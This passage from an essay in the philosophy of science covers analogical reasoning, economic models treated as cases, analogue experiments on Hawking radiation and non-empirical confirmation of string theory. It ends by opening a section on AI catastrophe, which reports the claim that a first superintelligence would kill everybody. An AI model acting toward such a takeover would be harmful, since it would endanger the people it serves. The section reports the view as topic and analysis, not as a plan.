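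As a compromise, Salmon proposed that analogies help to set the probability of a hypothesis before anyone tests it. That lets an analogy matter without treating old knowledge as new evidence, but it gives no rule for how high the probability should be. Norton doubts that a correct probability always exists. The evidence for the conservation of energy, for example, is very strong, but he thinks it is futile to express that strength as a probability.

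People who think an analogy shows only that a hypothesis is plausible want observations of the target itself, such as whether meperidine relieves pain in a rabbit and then in a person. Those who think an analogy can make a hypothesis more probable would also accept evidence from similar cases, such as how often compounds that make animals' tails curl have turned out to relieve pain.

Such a record would make the calculation simple. Suppose 2% of new compounds relieve pain as morphine does, 80% of those make mice curl their tails, and 1% of the rest do too. Out of 1,000 compounds, 16 painkillers and about 10 others would curl tails, so a compound that curled tails would have a 62% chance of being a painkiller. The argument based on old knowledge doesn't apply here, because Schaumann's observation of the tails was new evidence about meperidine.

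Nobody had figures like these in 1934, but pharmacologists could in principle have collected them by testing more compounds. For the light of hydrogen, there was no set of similar cases in which people already knew how the light arose. An argument from a single source, such as the one from human evolution to the training of AI systems, has the same problem. People can still give the conclusion a probability, but they have to base it on what they know about the causes, because the resemblance doesn't supply one.

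How strong an analogy needs to be also depends on what people use it to justify. Thébault points out that speculative evidence can't justify risky actions. The curled tails were a good reason to give meperidine to rabbits, but not to sell it as a painkiller. They were also a good reason to suspect that it was addictive and to keep it locked up until someone had checked.

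## Treating models as cases to compare with the world

The source of an analogy can also be invented, unlike morphine, which is a real drug. Economists routinely invent buyers and sellers, make assumptions about them that are often plainly false, and prove what these imaginary people would do. The psychologist Amos Tversky used to say that if someone gave him an axiom about individual behaviour, he would design an experiment to refute it. Most economists accept such refutations and keep using the models.

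Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) explain in *Economic Models as Analogies* why this may be reasonable. They suggest that economists often treat a model as a case rather than a general rule about the world. An economist can compare a real market with an imaginary one, as a lawyer compares a new dispute with old ones.

### Used cars, degrees and peacocks

Their main example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from 0 to 10,000 dollars, with all values equally common, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 8,000 dollars, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 4,000 dollars to their owners and 6,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 8,000. At any lower price, the owners of the better cars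 won't sell, and the remaining cars are still worth on average only three quarters of the price to a buyer. So nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Treated as a case, Akerlof's model describes only what its imaginary people would do, and the proof shows that they would do it. The general rule that "markets collapse when buyers can't judge quality" is false, since people buy millions of used cars every year. An economist studying a real market therefore has to judge how similar it is to the model. It is less similar if buyers can hire a mechanic or dealers offer warranties. The economist can also compare the steps of the proof with experience. For example, most people have at some point refused to pay much for something because they couldn't tell how good it was.

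On this view, invented cases have the same standing as experiments, statistics and historical episodes. All are cases that may or may not resemble the situation of interest. Economists already ask how widely an experiment's result holds beyond its original setting, which they call its external validity. A single case can refute a rule but not another case, because neither case is a claim about the other.

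Some invented cases resemble situations their inventors never had in mind. In 1973 Michael Spence described a job market where employers can see whether a worker has a degree but not how able the worker is. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by 50,000 dollars. Getting one costs an able worker 30,000 dollars in money and effort, and a less able worker 80,000. Only the able workers will get degrees, so employers are right to pay graduates more, even if a degree teaches nothing useful.

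Gilboa and colleagues imagine a student who knows this model and hears about a lawyer, new in town, who has signed a five-year office lease although a six-month lease was available at the same rate. The student should recognize that the lawyer corresponds to the worker, the clients to the employers and the long lease to the degree. Only a good lawyer can expect to earn enough to make a long lease worthwhile, so clients can treat the lease as a sign of the lawyer's ability. A very good student might even work out why peacocks have such heavy tails. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that the tail is a handicap only a strong bird can survive, which makes it a sign of strength.

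### The similarity function

Usually several cases resemble the new situation, and they suggest different outcomes. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics: Between Prediction and Criticism*, describe the economist as in effect taking a weighted average of what the cases suggest, with more weight on the more similar ones. If case $i$ had circumstances $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the prediction for new circumstances $x$ is

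$$\hat{y}=\frac{\sum_i s(x_i,x)\,y_i}{\sum_i s(x_i,x)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity function, a stated rule for how much weight each known case gets.

Their favourite illustration is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second rejects it, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the second will accept any positive amount, so the first offers as little as possible. But when Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the experiment in 1982, many players offered much more than that. In later experiments too, people often rejected very small offers.

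Suppose the theoretical case says that players offer 1% of the money and the experimental case says that they offer 40%. An economist wants to predict the offers in a new game for small sums between strangers. This is much more like the experiment, so the economist gives the theory a weight of 0.2 and the experiment a weight of 0.8:

$$0.2\times 1\%+0.8\times 40\%\approx 32\%$$

With the weights reversed, the prediction is about 9%. Someone might prefer those weights for a game played for millions of dollars, because giving up even 1% of 10 million dollars out of pride would mean losing 100,000 dollars. The example of a game with such high stakes comes from *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022).

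The formula is a simplification, and Gilboa and colleagues warn that statistical estimation of this kind is poorly suited to theoretical cases. Repeating an experiment provides new evidence, but proving the same theorem again does not. If ten economists published the same model of the ultimatum game and each copy got a weight of 0.2, the prediction would fall from 32% to 12%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about how people play.

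A related problem is that theorists can choose their results. A theorist who assumes that players care about fairness can produce a case in which they offer half the money. An experimenter can choose the players and the stakes, but not what the players do, so it is hard to accept that theoretical and experimental cases have the same standing. A theoretical case shows what follows from certain assumptions, so it deserves weight only if there is some reason to think those assumptions are roughly true of the new situation, or that their falsity doesn't matter.

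### What it takes to be wrong

If cases can't refute each other, it is unclear whether anything could count against this method. Gilboa and colleagues concede that it produces refutable claims only if someone first specifies the similarity function and how to turn similarities into a prediction.

If players in the new game offer 25% on average, an economist who hadn't fixed the weights beforehand could say afterwards that the theory deserved a weight of 0.38, which gives that figure. The economist could find weights to fit any average offer from 1% to 40%. The method still rules out averages above 40%, so it makes a weak pattern prediction of the kind Hayek defended. But if somebody adds the case where players offer half the money, the method no longer rules out an average of 45%.

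An economist could instead announce in advance that the theory gets a weight of 0.2 in games for less than a day's pay and 0.8 in games for more than a year's pay. The predicted offers would then be 32% and 9%. Repeated offers of 35% of a year's pay would refute the similarity function, but not the theorem or the earlier experiments. With enough past cases, statisticians can also estimate which similarity function would have predicted them best, and then test it on new cases.

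Economists rarely do this. They publish the model, perhaps hint at where it applies, and leave readers to judge the similarity. Gilboa and colleagues see an advantage in separating the "hard" knowledge of cases from the "soft" judgement of similarity, since people can agree on a proof while disagreeing about where it is relevant. But the prediction depends on the soft judgement. In the ultimatum game, the same two cases gave 32% or 9% depending on how they were weighted.

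Treating models as cases also gives economists an incentive to apply them too widely. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman remarked that psychologists define the scope of their models very carefully, while economists tend to see examples of theirs everywhere. Gilboa and colleagues explain that psychologists risk refutation if they claim too much, whereas an economist who offers a model only as a case has nothing to lose from a far-fetched comparison. If the comparison catches on, the model becomes more popular.

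### Why simple models are easier to use

Making a model more realistic can make it harder to see which other cases it resembles. If Spence had added scholarships, different kinds of college, and students who enrol because they are bored, few people would have connected his model with the lawyer, and even fewer with the peacock.

Gilboa and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument. They define an analogy as a way of pairing each item in one situation with a different item in another. It is perfect if every relation that holds among the items in the first also holds among their partners in the second, and every relation that fails there fails here too. If the model has $k$ items and the real situation has $n$, the number of possible pairings is

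$$n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)=\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

A model with four items can be matched to a situation with twenty in 116,280 ways, which a computer can check almost instantly. With ten items in the model, there are about 670 billion ways.

The paper shows that deciding whether a perfect analogy exists is NP-complete. A proposed analogy is easy to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast on all large examples. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

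The proof uses a single relation, such as "knows". If a model consists of $k$ people who all know each other, finding a perfect analogy for it in a town means finding $k$ townspeople who all know each other, a problem that computer scientists had already proved NP-complete.

General rules face the same difficulty. To show that a case refutes a rule, someone must first show that the rule applies to the case, which also requires a perfect analogy. Complicated rules are therefore hard to apply, and simple rules soon turn out to have exceptions. A simple case is easy to apply and can't have exceptions, which makes cases attractive to economists. But the lack of exceptions is somewhat less of an advantage than it seems, since a case has none only because it doesn't cover any other situation.

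The theorem is about the hardest examples, and people can make the search easier, for example by using a shared vocabulary. In 1929 Harold Hotelling described two shops on a street whose customers go to whichever is nearer. Each shop gains customers by moving towards the other, so both end up in the middle. Hotelling noticed that two political parties might move to the centre for the same reason. The similarity is easy to see once economists call both shops and parties "players" and their positions "strategies".

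The argument explains why economists like simple models, but it doesn't show that simple models predict better. A model with only four items will fit many situations, including some that work completely differently.

### Sugden and Aydinonat's objections

In a 2022 paper, Gilboa and colleagues report that a theorist may present a model as an explanation of something real and then, "when facing an aggressive audience", call it merely an exercise in exploring the standard assumptions. They say they are describing what economists do, not recommending it. The economist Robert Sugden calls this practice bad faith in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (2023). The "aggressive" audience may simply know the evidence, and the theorist can return to the original claim in front of people who don't.

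Sugden gives an example from behavioural economics. People usually demand much more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. This seemed to contradict the standard theory of choice, but its defenders suggested that people might have no reason to answer surveys truthfully, or that the gap might be an effect of income. Sugden and others tested both explanations by using real money and allowing for income, and the gap remained. If the defenders had then said that they had never believed their explanations and were only showing that the theory could accommodate the facts, the experimenters would have wasted their time.

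Sugden was replying to the 2022 paper, but the objection also applies to the idea that a model is only a case. Someone who uses Akerlof's model to argue that a real market will fail has made a claim about that market. If the market thrives, they can't defend that claim by saying the theorem is still true.

Sugden accepts that we can learn from imaginary worlds. He admires Akerlof's model and one by Thomas Schelling, who put dimes and pennies on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. Schelling moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins ended up sharply segregated, although the rule represented no more than a mild dislike of being in a small minority. Sugden calls this a "credible world", realistic in the way a novel can be. Schelling built it to find out why real neighbourhoods are segregated, but that aim doesn't make his explanation true. Other philosophers,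 including Emrah Aydinonat, think he showed only how segregation *could* arise without strong prejudice.

Aydinonat's own objections in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices* are more directly about similarity. He complains that similarity is too vague to be useful, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. He also thinks that Gilboa and his co-authors overlook how a false assumption can distort the parts of a model that matter.

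Hotelling's shops illustrate the second problem. Hotelling assumed that the cost of travelling to a shop is proportional to the distance. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and two colleagues assumed that the cost rises with the square of the distance, and let the shops choose their prices too. In their version, the shops move to opposite ends of the street. Both versions have the same shops, street and customers, so someone judging their similarity to a real town would probably give them about equal weight. But they make opposite predictions, and averaging them gives a result that matches neither version.

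Aydinonat prefers to treat a model as one premise in an argument and to write down the other premises. For example, using Hotelling's model to explain why rival airlines schedule their flights at almost the same times assumes that departure times work like positions on a street. It also assumes that the airlines compete only on price and timing, and that something, perhaps a regulation, stopped them from competing on price. Researchers can check each assumption. Listing and checking premises in this way is close to what Hesse and Bartha asked of any analogy, and it is much more informative than a single similarity score.

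The formula can still be useful after these checks. If they show that one case shares the relevant causes with the new situation and another doesn't, the first should get most of the weight. But the result then depends mostly on the reasons for the weights, so people should debate those reasons.

### Using theories to criticise arguments

Gilboa and colleagues (2018) defend a more modest use of economic theory. They suggest that a theory can be useful for criticising other people's reasoning even if it makes no predictions.

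Suppose that people buy 10 million bottles of wine a year, and a government minister expects a planned tax of one dollar a bottle to raise 10 million dollars. An economist can point out that the tax will probably make wine more expensive, so people may buy less of it. Even if the economist has no idea whether the tax will raise 9 million dollars or 6 million, the minister's calculation is faulty because it assumes without argument that sales will stay the same.

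The paper precisely defines the difference between prediction and criticism. Economists can usually describe a real situation in several acceptable ways. A theory *predicts* an outcome if the outcome follows from the theory under every acceptable description. Economists can use the theory to *criticise* an argument if the argument's conclusion follows under only some of those descriptions, or none. In the ultimatum game, players may care only about money, or they may also care about fairness. Game theory therefore doesn't predict a low offer, but economists can use it to show that someone who does predict one is relying on an unstated assumption that players care only about money.

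But the paper doesn't specify which descriptions are acceptable. It takes the list as given and calls the choice largely a social process. This leaves much the same gap as the missing similarity function did, because economists can always save a theory by accepting one more description. Gilboa and colleagues quote another remark of Tversky's, that theories "are not refuted; they are embarrassed". In their view, a theory is embarrassed when the list of descriptions needed to save it grows too long or too strange.

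Aydinonat doubts that a model can support much criticism by itself. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules would achieve little because drivers who feel safer drive faster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people used the same reasoning against compulsory face masks, saying that people in masks would take more risks and that the authorities should first prove that the benefits would outweigh that added risk. Aydinonat points out that these critics demanded evidence from the other side while offering only a simple model themselves. Even for cars, the evidence that drivers respond this way is mixed.

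The model does show that the argument "masks block some of the virus, so infections will fall" is incomplete, because it leaves out how people will behave. A single consistent story is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but not that the conclusion is false or even unlikely. To show that, the critics would have needed to find out how much more risk people take when they wear masks. The economist who criticised the wine tax had a stronger case, because there is plenty of evidence that people buy less of most things when the price goes up.

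## Evidence for physical theories beyond the reach of experiment

Physicists can't always check a theory against the thing it describes. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off heat, and nearly all theoretical physicists believe this, although nobody has detected the heat. Some philosophers think experiments on a stand-in for a black hole could provide evidence for claims like this. Others look for evidence in the research itself, such as a long search that has found no rival theory.

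### Why nobody can detect Hawking radiation

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that even light cannot get out, and its boundary is called the event horizon. Hawking worked out what quantum theory implies near such a boundary. In the popular picture, which is only a rough guide to the mathematics, pairs of light particles keep forming just outside the horizon. One of each pair falls in and the other escapes. To a distant observer the black hole looks like a warm object with the temperature

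$$T=\frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G k_B M}$$

where $M$ is its mass and the other symbols are constants of nature. The heavier the black hole, the colder it is. One with the mass of the sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The microwave radiation that fills all of space, left over from the early universe, has a temperature of 2.7 degrees, which is more than 40 million times higher. Thébault compares the task to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb.

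Only a black hole lighter than the moon would be warmer than the cosmic microwave background. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, note that researchers have been using the Fermi space telescope to look for traces of small black holes from the early universe, but nobody has found one.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt Hawking radiation. Light moving away from a horizon stretches to longer wavelengths, and the closer it starts, the more it stretches. If we trace the radiation back from a distant observer to the horizon, its wavelength soon falls below the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres. Physicists expect their present theories to fail at that scale, and they have no tested replacement. Hawking's calculation therefore relies on a theory at a scale where it probably doesn't hold, which is known as the trans-Planckian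 problem.

### Sound that cannot escape

In *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) recount that in 1972 the physicist William Unruh explained black holes to a seminar by describing a fish that screams inside a waterfall. If the water falls faster than sound travels through it, the scream never reaches any fish above.

In 1981 Unruh showed that the comparison is mathematically exact in some cases. Sound in a smoothly flowing fluid obeys an equation of the same form as light near a black hole. The term that marks the horizon is

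$$c^2-\frac{2GM}{r}\quad\text{for light,}\qquad\qquad c_s^2-v^2\quad\text{for sound.}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $r$ the distance from the black hole's centre, $c_s$ the speed of sound and $v$ the speed of the fluid. Each term falls to zero at a horizon. For sound, that is where the fluid starts to move faster than sound can travel against it. Unruh could therefore repeat Hawking's derivation with sound in place of light. He concluded that a sonic horizon should give off a faint hiss, with a temperature set by how steeply the speed of the flow changes there:

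$$T=\frac{\hbar}{2\pi k_B}\,\frac{dv}{dr}$$

If the flow speeds up by one metre per second over each millimetre, the predicted radiation has a temperature of about a billionth of a degree, which nobody could detect in ordinary water. Experimenters have sent waves against the current in water tanks and seen the horizon convert them as the theory implies, but a black hole would have to radiate without anyone sending waves at it.

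The fluid also has a trans-Planckian problem. If we trace the hiss back to the sonic horizon, its wavelength becomes shorter than the distance between atoms, where the equations no longer apply because they treat the fluid as smooth. But experimenters can build the fluid system and test whether the hiss appears anyway.

### Steinhauer's experiments

Jeff Steinhauer and his group at the Technion in Israel used a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms move as a single quantum fluid. They held a thin line of rubidium atoms in a narrow laser beam and swept a sharp step in energy along the line. The gas flowed more slowly than sound on one side of the step and faster on the other.

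Steinhauer repeated the experiment 4,600 times over six days for the result he reported in 2016. Nobody can see inside a black hole, but he could measure the density of the gas on both sides of the sonic horizon. Every phonon (the smallest unit of sound) that escapes should have a partner that the flow carries away. He reported that the partners were entangled, meaning that their correlation was too strong to arise without quantum effects.

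Some physicists disputed this. Physics World's *Thermal spectrum of analogue black hole* reports that Ulf Leonhardt, who studies artificial horizons in optical fibres, re-analysed the 2016 data and concluded that the effect was a statistical artefact. He also rejected Steinhauer's 2014 claim to have seen radiation growing between two horizons. Steinhauer's group then spent almost three years making 21 improvements to the apparatus. In 2019 they reported how much energy came out at each frequency, and the pattern matched that of a warm body with a definite temperature. This convinced Leonhardt and the theorist James Anglin, but Anglin doubted that such a clean system would teach physicists much about real black holes. He thinks the important mysteries arise when the radiation affects its source, for instance by making the black hole shrink.

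There is now good evidence that sonic horizons radiate. Physicists disagree about whether we can learn anything about black holes from this. In 2016 Steinhauer spoke of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while the physicist Daniel Harlow said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

### The universality argument

Leonhardt questioned whether the experiments showed what really happened in the apparatus (their internal validity), while Harlow questioned whether the result holds anywhere else (their external validity). Ordinary experiments also need external validity. To find out how well the iron in the earth's core conducts heat, geophysicists squeeze a sample between diamonds, heat it with a laser, and assume that the iron in the core behaves the same way. But their sample and the core are both iron, whereas a line of rubidium atoms and a black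 hole have little in common beyond an equation.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that a universality argument can bridge this gap by giving reasons why a phenomenon does not depend on the details in which source and target differ. For example, some metals and fluids follow the same mathematical law as they change from one state to another, although they consist of different atoms.

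The best-known universality argument for Hawking radiation comes from a 2005 paper by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold. They changed the equations at short wavelengths in many ways, to represent different kinds of unknown physics, and found that the radiation stayed almost the same under certain conditions. For example, the shortest waves must start in their lowest energy state, as judged by someone falling freely through the horizon, and must adjust much faster than their surroundings change. If fluids and black holes both meet the conditions, both should radiate, whatever they are made of.

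Besides theory and a single experiment, Dardashti and colleagues wanted experimenters to find the effect in several very different materials, which would show that the universality argument works at least where it can be tested. In 2017 they did not claim that anyone had met this standard.

### What several experiments add up to

A simplified calculation shows how the support would build up. Let $X$ be the assumption that short-distance physics does not disrupt the radiation in systems with a horizon, and suppose its prior probability is 0.5. Each system, including a black hole, radiates with probability 0.9 if $X$ is true and 0.5 if $X$ is false. Once we know whether $X$ is true, learning whether some systems radiate does not change the probability that another does.

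Before any experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70$. If one laboratory system turns out to radiate, the probability of $X$ rises to $0.45/0.70$, or about 0.64. The probability that black holes radiate then rises to $0.64\times0.9+0.36\times0.5$, or about 0.76.

| Kinds of system found to radiate | Probability of $X$ | Probability that black holes radiate |
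|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.899 |

Adding more laboratory systems cannot raise the last column above 0.90. They can make $X$ practically certain, but there is still a 10% chance that something specific to black holes prevents them from radiating.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, proved that this happens in general. They call it saturation. If $x$ is the prior probability of $X$, and the target shows the effect with probability $m_1$ if $X$ is true and $m_0$ if it is false, then the most that any number of experiments can add is

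$$(1-x)(m_1-m_0)$$

In the example this is $0.5\times0.4=0.20$, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.90. With their illustrative figures, three or four successful experiments provided nearly all the available support when $x$ was above 0.5. For someone who doubts $X$, the probability can rise further, but it rises more slowly. At $x=0.1$ the probability for black holes starts at 0.54, and the first success raises it only to 0.57.

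Unlike the simplified version, their full model also allows for misleading experiments. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time when the effect is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. The first positive result then raises the probability of the effect in black holes from 0.70 to 0.74, instead of 0.76. More experiments can make up the difference if they don't all share the same error, but the probability still can't rise above 0.90.

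A more surprising theorem in the same paper is that, all else being equal, an experiment provides less evidence about black holes when physicists already understand the laboratory system well. This is because a result they expected anyway does little to support $X$. This may be a serious problem for Steinhauer's experiments. Thébault describes a 2009 calculation by Alessio Recati and others, who derived the radiation in a condensate from equations that still hold at distances where the condensate no longer behaves like a simple fluid. Someone who trusted that calculation might have given the experiment a 98% chance of success if $X$ is true and a 95% chance if it is false. Its success would then have raised the probability for black holes from 0.70 to about 0.703.

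Dardashti and colleagues accept that prior knowledge of this kind would block the inference, but they think the short-distance problem leaves the effect in real doubt for every kind of system. They seem to overstate the doubt for condensates, which physicists understand better than almost any other fluid.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Crowther and colleagues think that using analogue experiments to confirm Hawking radiation is circular. In their view, the experiments can at best show that anything our present theory of black holes describes accurately would radiate, not that real black holes fit the theory. An engineer can learn about resonance in a pendulum by studying an electrical circuit that obeys the same equation, because people have checked that pendulums obey it. Nobody can check whether black holes fit the theory from which Hawking derived the radiation, and Crowther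 and colleagues argue that if we assume they do, we have already assumed the radiation.

The theory treats particles by quantum theory and gravity by Einstein's general relativity, and it ignores the particles' effect on gravity. It has had few tests of its own. Besides Hawking radiation, its main specific prediction concerns slight differences in density in the early universe. Astronomers have observed the predicted pattern, but the prediction also relies on cosmic inflation, the disputed idea that the universe once expanded extremely fast. At least one rival account predicts the same pattern without using the theory. Crowther and colleagues also point out that Unruh and Schützhold assume a preferred state of motion at the Planck scale, which ordinary experiments have made unlikely.

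Crowther and colleagues answer the Bayesian version with an example from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist believes that anything organised in the right way is conscious, even the population of China if its members were organised like the parts of a mind. A dualist gives this view a probability of 1%. Observing thousands of conscious humans will not, and should not, persuade the dualist that China could be conscious, because humans are not the disputed case. Crowther and colleagues likewise deny that laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes without anyone observing one. They object to the link between $X$ and black holes, whatever probability people give it.

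Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that the charge confuses two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. Starting with a probability of 0.70 for Hawking radiation does not assume that the radiation exists, and no observation, even with a perfect telescope, could raise a starting probability of zero. An argument is rule-circular if it relies on the kind of inference it is supposed to justify. Evans and Thébault accept that this is a fair worry when people reason from accessible systems of one type to inaccessible systems of another. But scientists can test the step between types separately from the step from accessible to inaccessible systems. For the first, they can observe an effect in one accessible system, predict it in a different one, and then look for it. For the second, they have often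 reasoned successfully about places nobody can reach.

We cannot see the centre of a star because practically none of the light produced there reaches us directly. Astronomers still had good evidence about the nuclear reactions inside stars from the light of stars' surfaces, the brightness and age of stars in clusters, and the rates of nuclear reactions in particle accelerators. Neutrinos later provided a more direct test because they fly straight out of the core. The first measurements, in 1968, found fewer neutrinos than the theory predicted. It turned out that neutrinos change type on the way, and the early detectors had missed some types.

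This example shows that we can have evidence about a system we can't reach. It is less helpful for black holes, because accelerators use the same kinds of nuclei as stars contain, while analogue experiments use a different kind of system from a black hole. Evans and Thébault call this difference one of degree. They also concede that someone who finds the universality arguments implausible may reasonably think that no number of analogue experiments would make Hawking radiation well supported.

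We can include Crowther's point in the calculation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the present theory describes black holes well enough apart from the short-distance problem, so that the earlier figures apply. If it doesn't, let the chance of Hawking radiation be 10% whatever happens in the laboratory. The starting probability is then $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.10=0.46$, and the ceiling is $0.6\times0.90+0.4\times0.10=0.58$. The 60% stays fixed because experiments on fluids provide no evidence for or against it.

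Crowther and colleagues are right that analogue experiments leave the underlying theory untested, and that this lowers the maximum support they can provide. But the charge of begging the question is too strong. A rise from 0.46 towards 0.58 is real support, and it requires only that the theory *might* apply to black holes. The rise does depend on the 0.9 and the 0.5. Like the dualist, someone who thinks black holes are equally likely to radiate whether or not $X$ is true will learn nothing from the experiments. To change that person's mind, physicists would need some other reason to think black holes resemble fluids in this respect.

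### A middle position

In 2025 Grace Field published a paper on how universality arguments relate to empirical evidence, and Nappo and Cangiotti count her among the sceptics. Their own position is between the two camps. They agree that the universality argument is weak, since nobody knows whether black holes meet its conditions, and Unruh and Schützhold admitted that exceptions "do not appear to be unphysical". But Nappo and Cangiotti think the experiments still provide some evidence, as an ordinary analogy of the kind Hesse described.

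Nappo and Cangiotti rely on similarities that physicists can recognise without Hawking's calculation. Black holes and flowing fluids both have a lasting horizon. In both, waves have a maximum speed, and unknown or complicated physics at short distances could disturb them. Since none of this assumes that black holes radiate, the argument is not circular. They add that the charge of circularity would also rule out good arguments, such as Galileo's for mountains on the moon, which relied on an untested assumption about how light travels there.

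On this account, an analogue experiment addresses only the short-distance problem. Because of that problem, many physicists trust the general theory more than they trust its prediction of radiation, and a successful experiment gives them a reason to be more confident in the prediction. After one careful experiment, finding the effect in another material adds little support unless that material resembles a black hole in some new way.

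Nappo and Cangiotti also reject the advice to experiment on poorly understood materials, because an experimenter who doesn't understand a material can't tell whether a signal is radiation or something else. Their objection doesn't really contradict the theorem, which holds only if all else is equal. A strange material makes a success more informative, but it usually makes a false report more likely.

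Their probability model has almost the same structure as the Bayesian paper's, with a shared assumption that links the two systems, but the two accounts give different reasons for believing in the link. The weak point of their account is the requirement that no known difference break the analogy. Without a tested theory of space at the shortest distances, nobody is well placed to know of such a difference. Unruh granted that something could make gravity behave differently but wrote that "it is hard to imagine what that something could be", which supports the analogy only to the extent that physicists are good at imagining such things.

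### Evidence from a failed search

The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks that a failure to imagine alternatives can be evidence for a theory. His main example is string theory, according to which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. It is supposed to describe gravity and all the other forces together. No experiment has tested its central claims, but many physicists who have worked on it for decades are confident that it is on the right track. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) asks whether they could have good reasons for their confidence.

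Dawid defines non-empirical confirmation as an increase in a theory's probability due to evidence of a kind the theory could not predict. For instance, string theorists point out that physicists have tried hard to find another promising theory and have failed. String theory doesn't imply anything about the success of physicists, so it doesn't predict this failure, but Dawid argues that the failure can still support the theory.

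He also defends an argument from unexpected explanatory links. A theory seems more likely to be right if it solves a problem it was not designed to solve. For example, physicists first developed string theory around 1970 to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Its equations kept producing an unwanted particle with no mass. In 1974 physicists realised that this particle had the properties they expected of the one that carries gravity.

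His remaining argument is based on past success in the same field. Particle physicists had few alternatives to the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, when they developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and it then passed repeated tests. Experimenters found the last particle it required, the Higgs boson, in 2012, 48 years after theorists proposed it. If theories with this kind of support have usually succeeded, a new theory with the same kind of support is more likely to succeed too.

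In a 2015 paper, Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger used probability to argue that failing to find alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. If only a few theories are possible, the one physicists already have is more likely to be right, and a search for others is more likely to fail. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, and so evidence for the existing theory.

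To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that a theory has either no alternatives or exactly nine. If it has none, it is right. If it has nine, each of the ten theories is equally likely to be right. Physicists search for alternatives and find none. If the nine exist, a thorough search has a 20% chance of missing them all, and a superficial one has a 90% chance.

| Prior probability that no alternative exists | Theory's probability before the search | After a thorough search finds nothing | After a superficial search finds nothing |
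|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 57% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 29% | 15% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The result depends heavily on what people believed beforehand about the number of alternatives. After the same thorough search, one physicist is 85% confident and another is 29% confident. Someone who was already certain that the nine alternatives existed learns from the search only that they are hard to find.

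The argument also depends on what counts as an alternative. There are endless theories like the one in which steel loses half its strength next January, and if all of them count, nobody could believe that alternatives are few. So anyone making the argument has to exclude theories that fail some standard for a good theory, and then assume that nature meets that standard. Dawid makes the task somewhat easier by asking only whether a theory is viable, meaning it agrees with all the data anyone could collect within a stated range, such as collisions up to a certain energy. Two theories that make the same predictions throughout that range needn't compete, even if at most one of them is true.

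The quality of the search also matters. Physicists may have found no rival to string theory because there is none, or because the mathematics is very hard and most of the people able to do it were already working on string theory. The failure to find a rival does not distinguish between these explanations.

A theory that unexpectedly solves a second problem gains a little support, because it may have done so by being right. But the two problems may also be connected so that any solution to one would solve the other, in which case an undiscovered rival would have done just as well.

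A record of past success could do more, because it might replace the guesses in the table's first column with a frequency. If a historian found that 15 of 20 earlier theories without known rivals had passed their first serious tests, 75% would be a reasonable starting point for the next one. But it is hard to decide which theories belong on the list. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for what keeps the sun hot. No chemical fuel could last long enough, and the only adequate source he could find was the heat produced when gravity pulls matter together. He concluded that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, though he allowed that there might be sources of heat unknown to him. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old and is powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody in 1862 could have thought of.

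Critics such as the physicist Carlo Rovelli complain that the word "confirmation" suggests a theory no longer needs testing. Dawid replies that he means only a rise in probability, and that such arguments can't be conclusive. He also contrasts fundamental physics with medicine. Medical researchers may use such arguments to choose which treatment to study, but they ultimately need a cure that has passed its tests. Physicists who study gravity at the smallest scales mainly want to know what the world is like, so it is worth their knowing that a theory is probably right, even if nobody can test it in their lifetime.

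## Whether theories of AI catastrophe make checkable predictions

Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Companies are trying to, and according to the best-known theory, building the first one would kill everybody. People with a theory about superintelligence therefore can't leave the decisive test to a later generation, as string theorists can.

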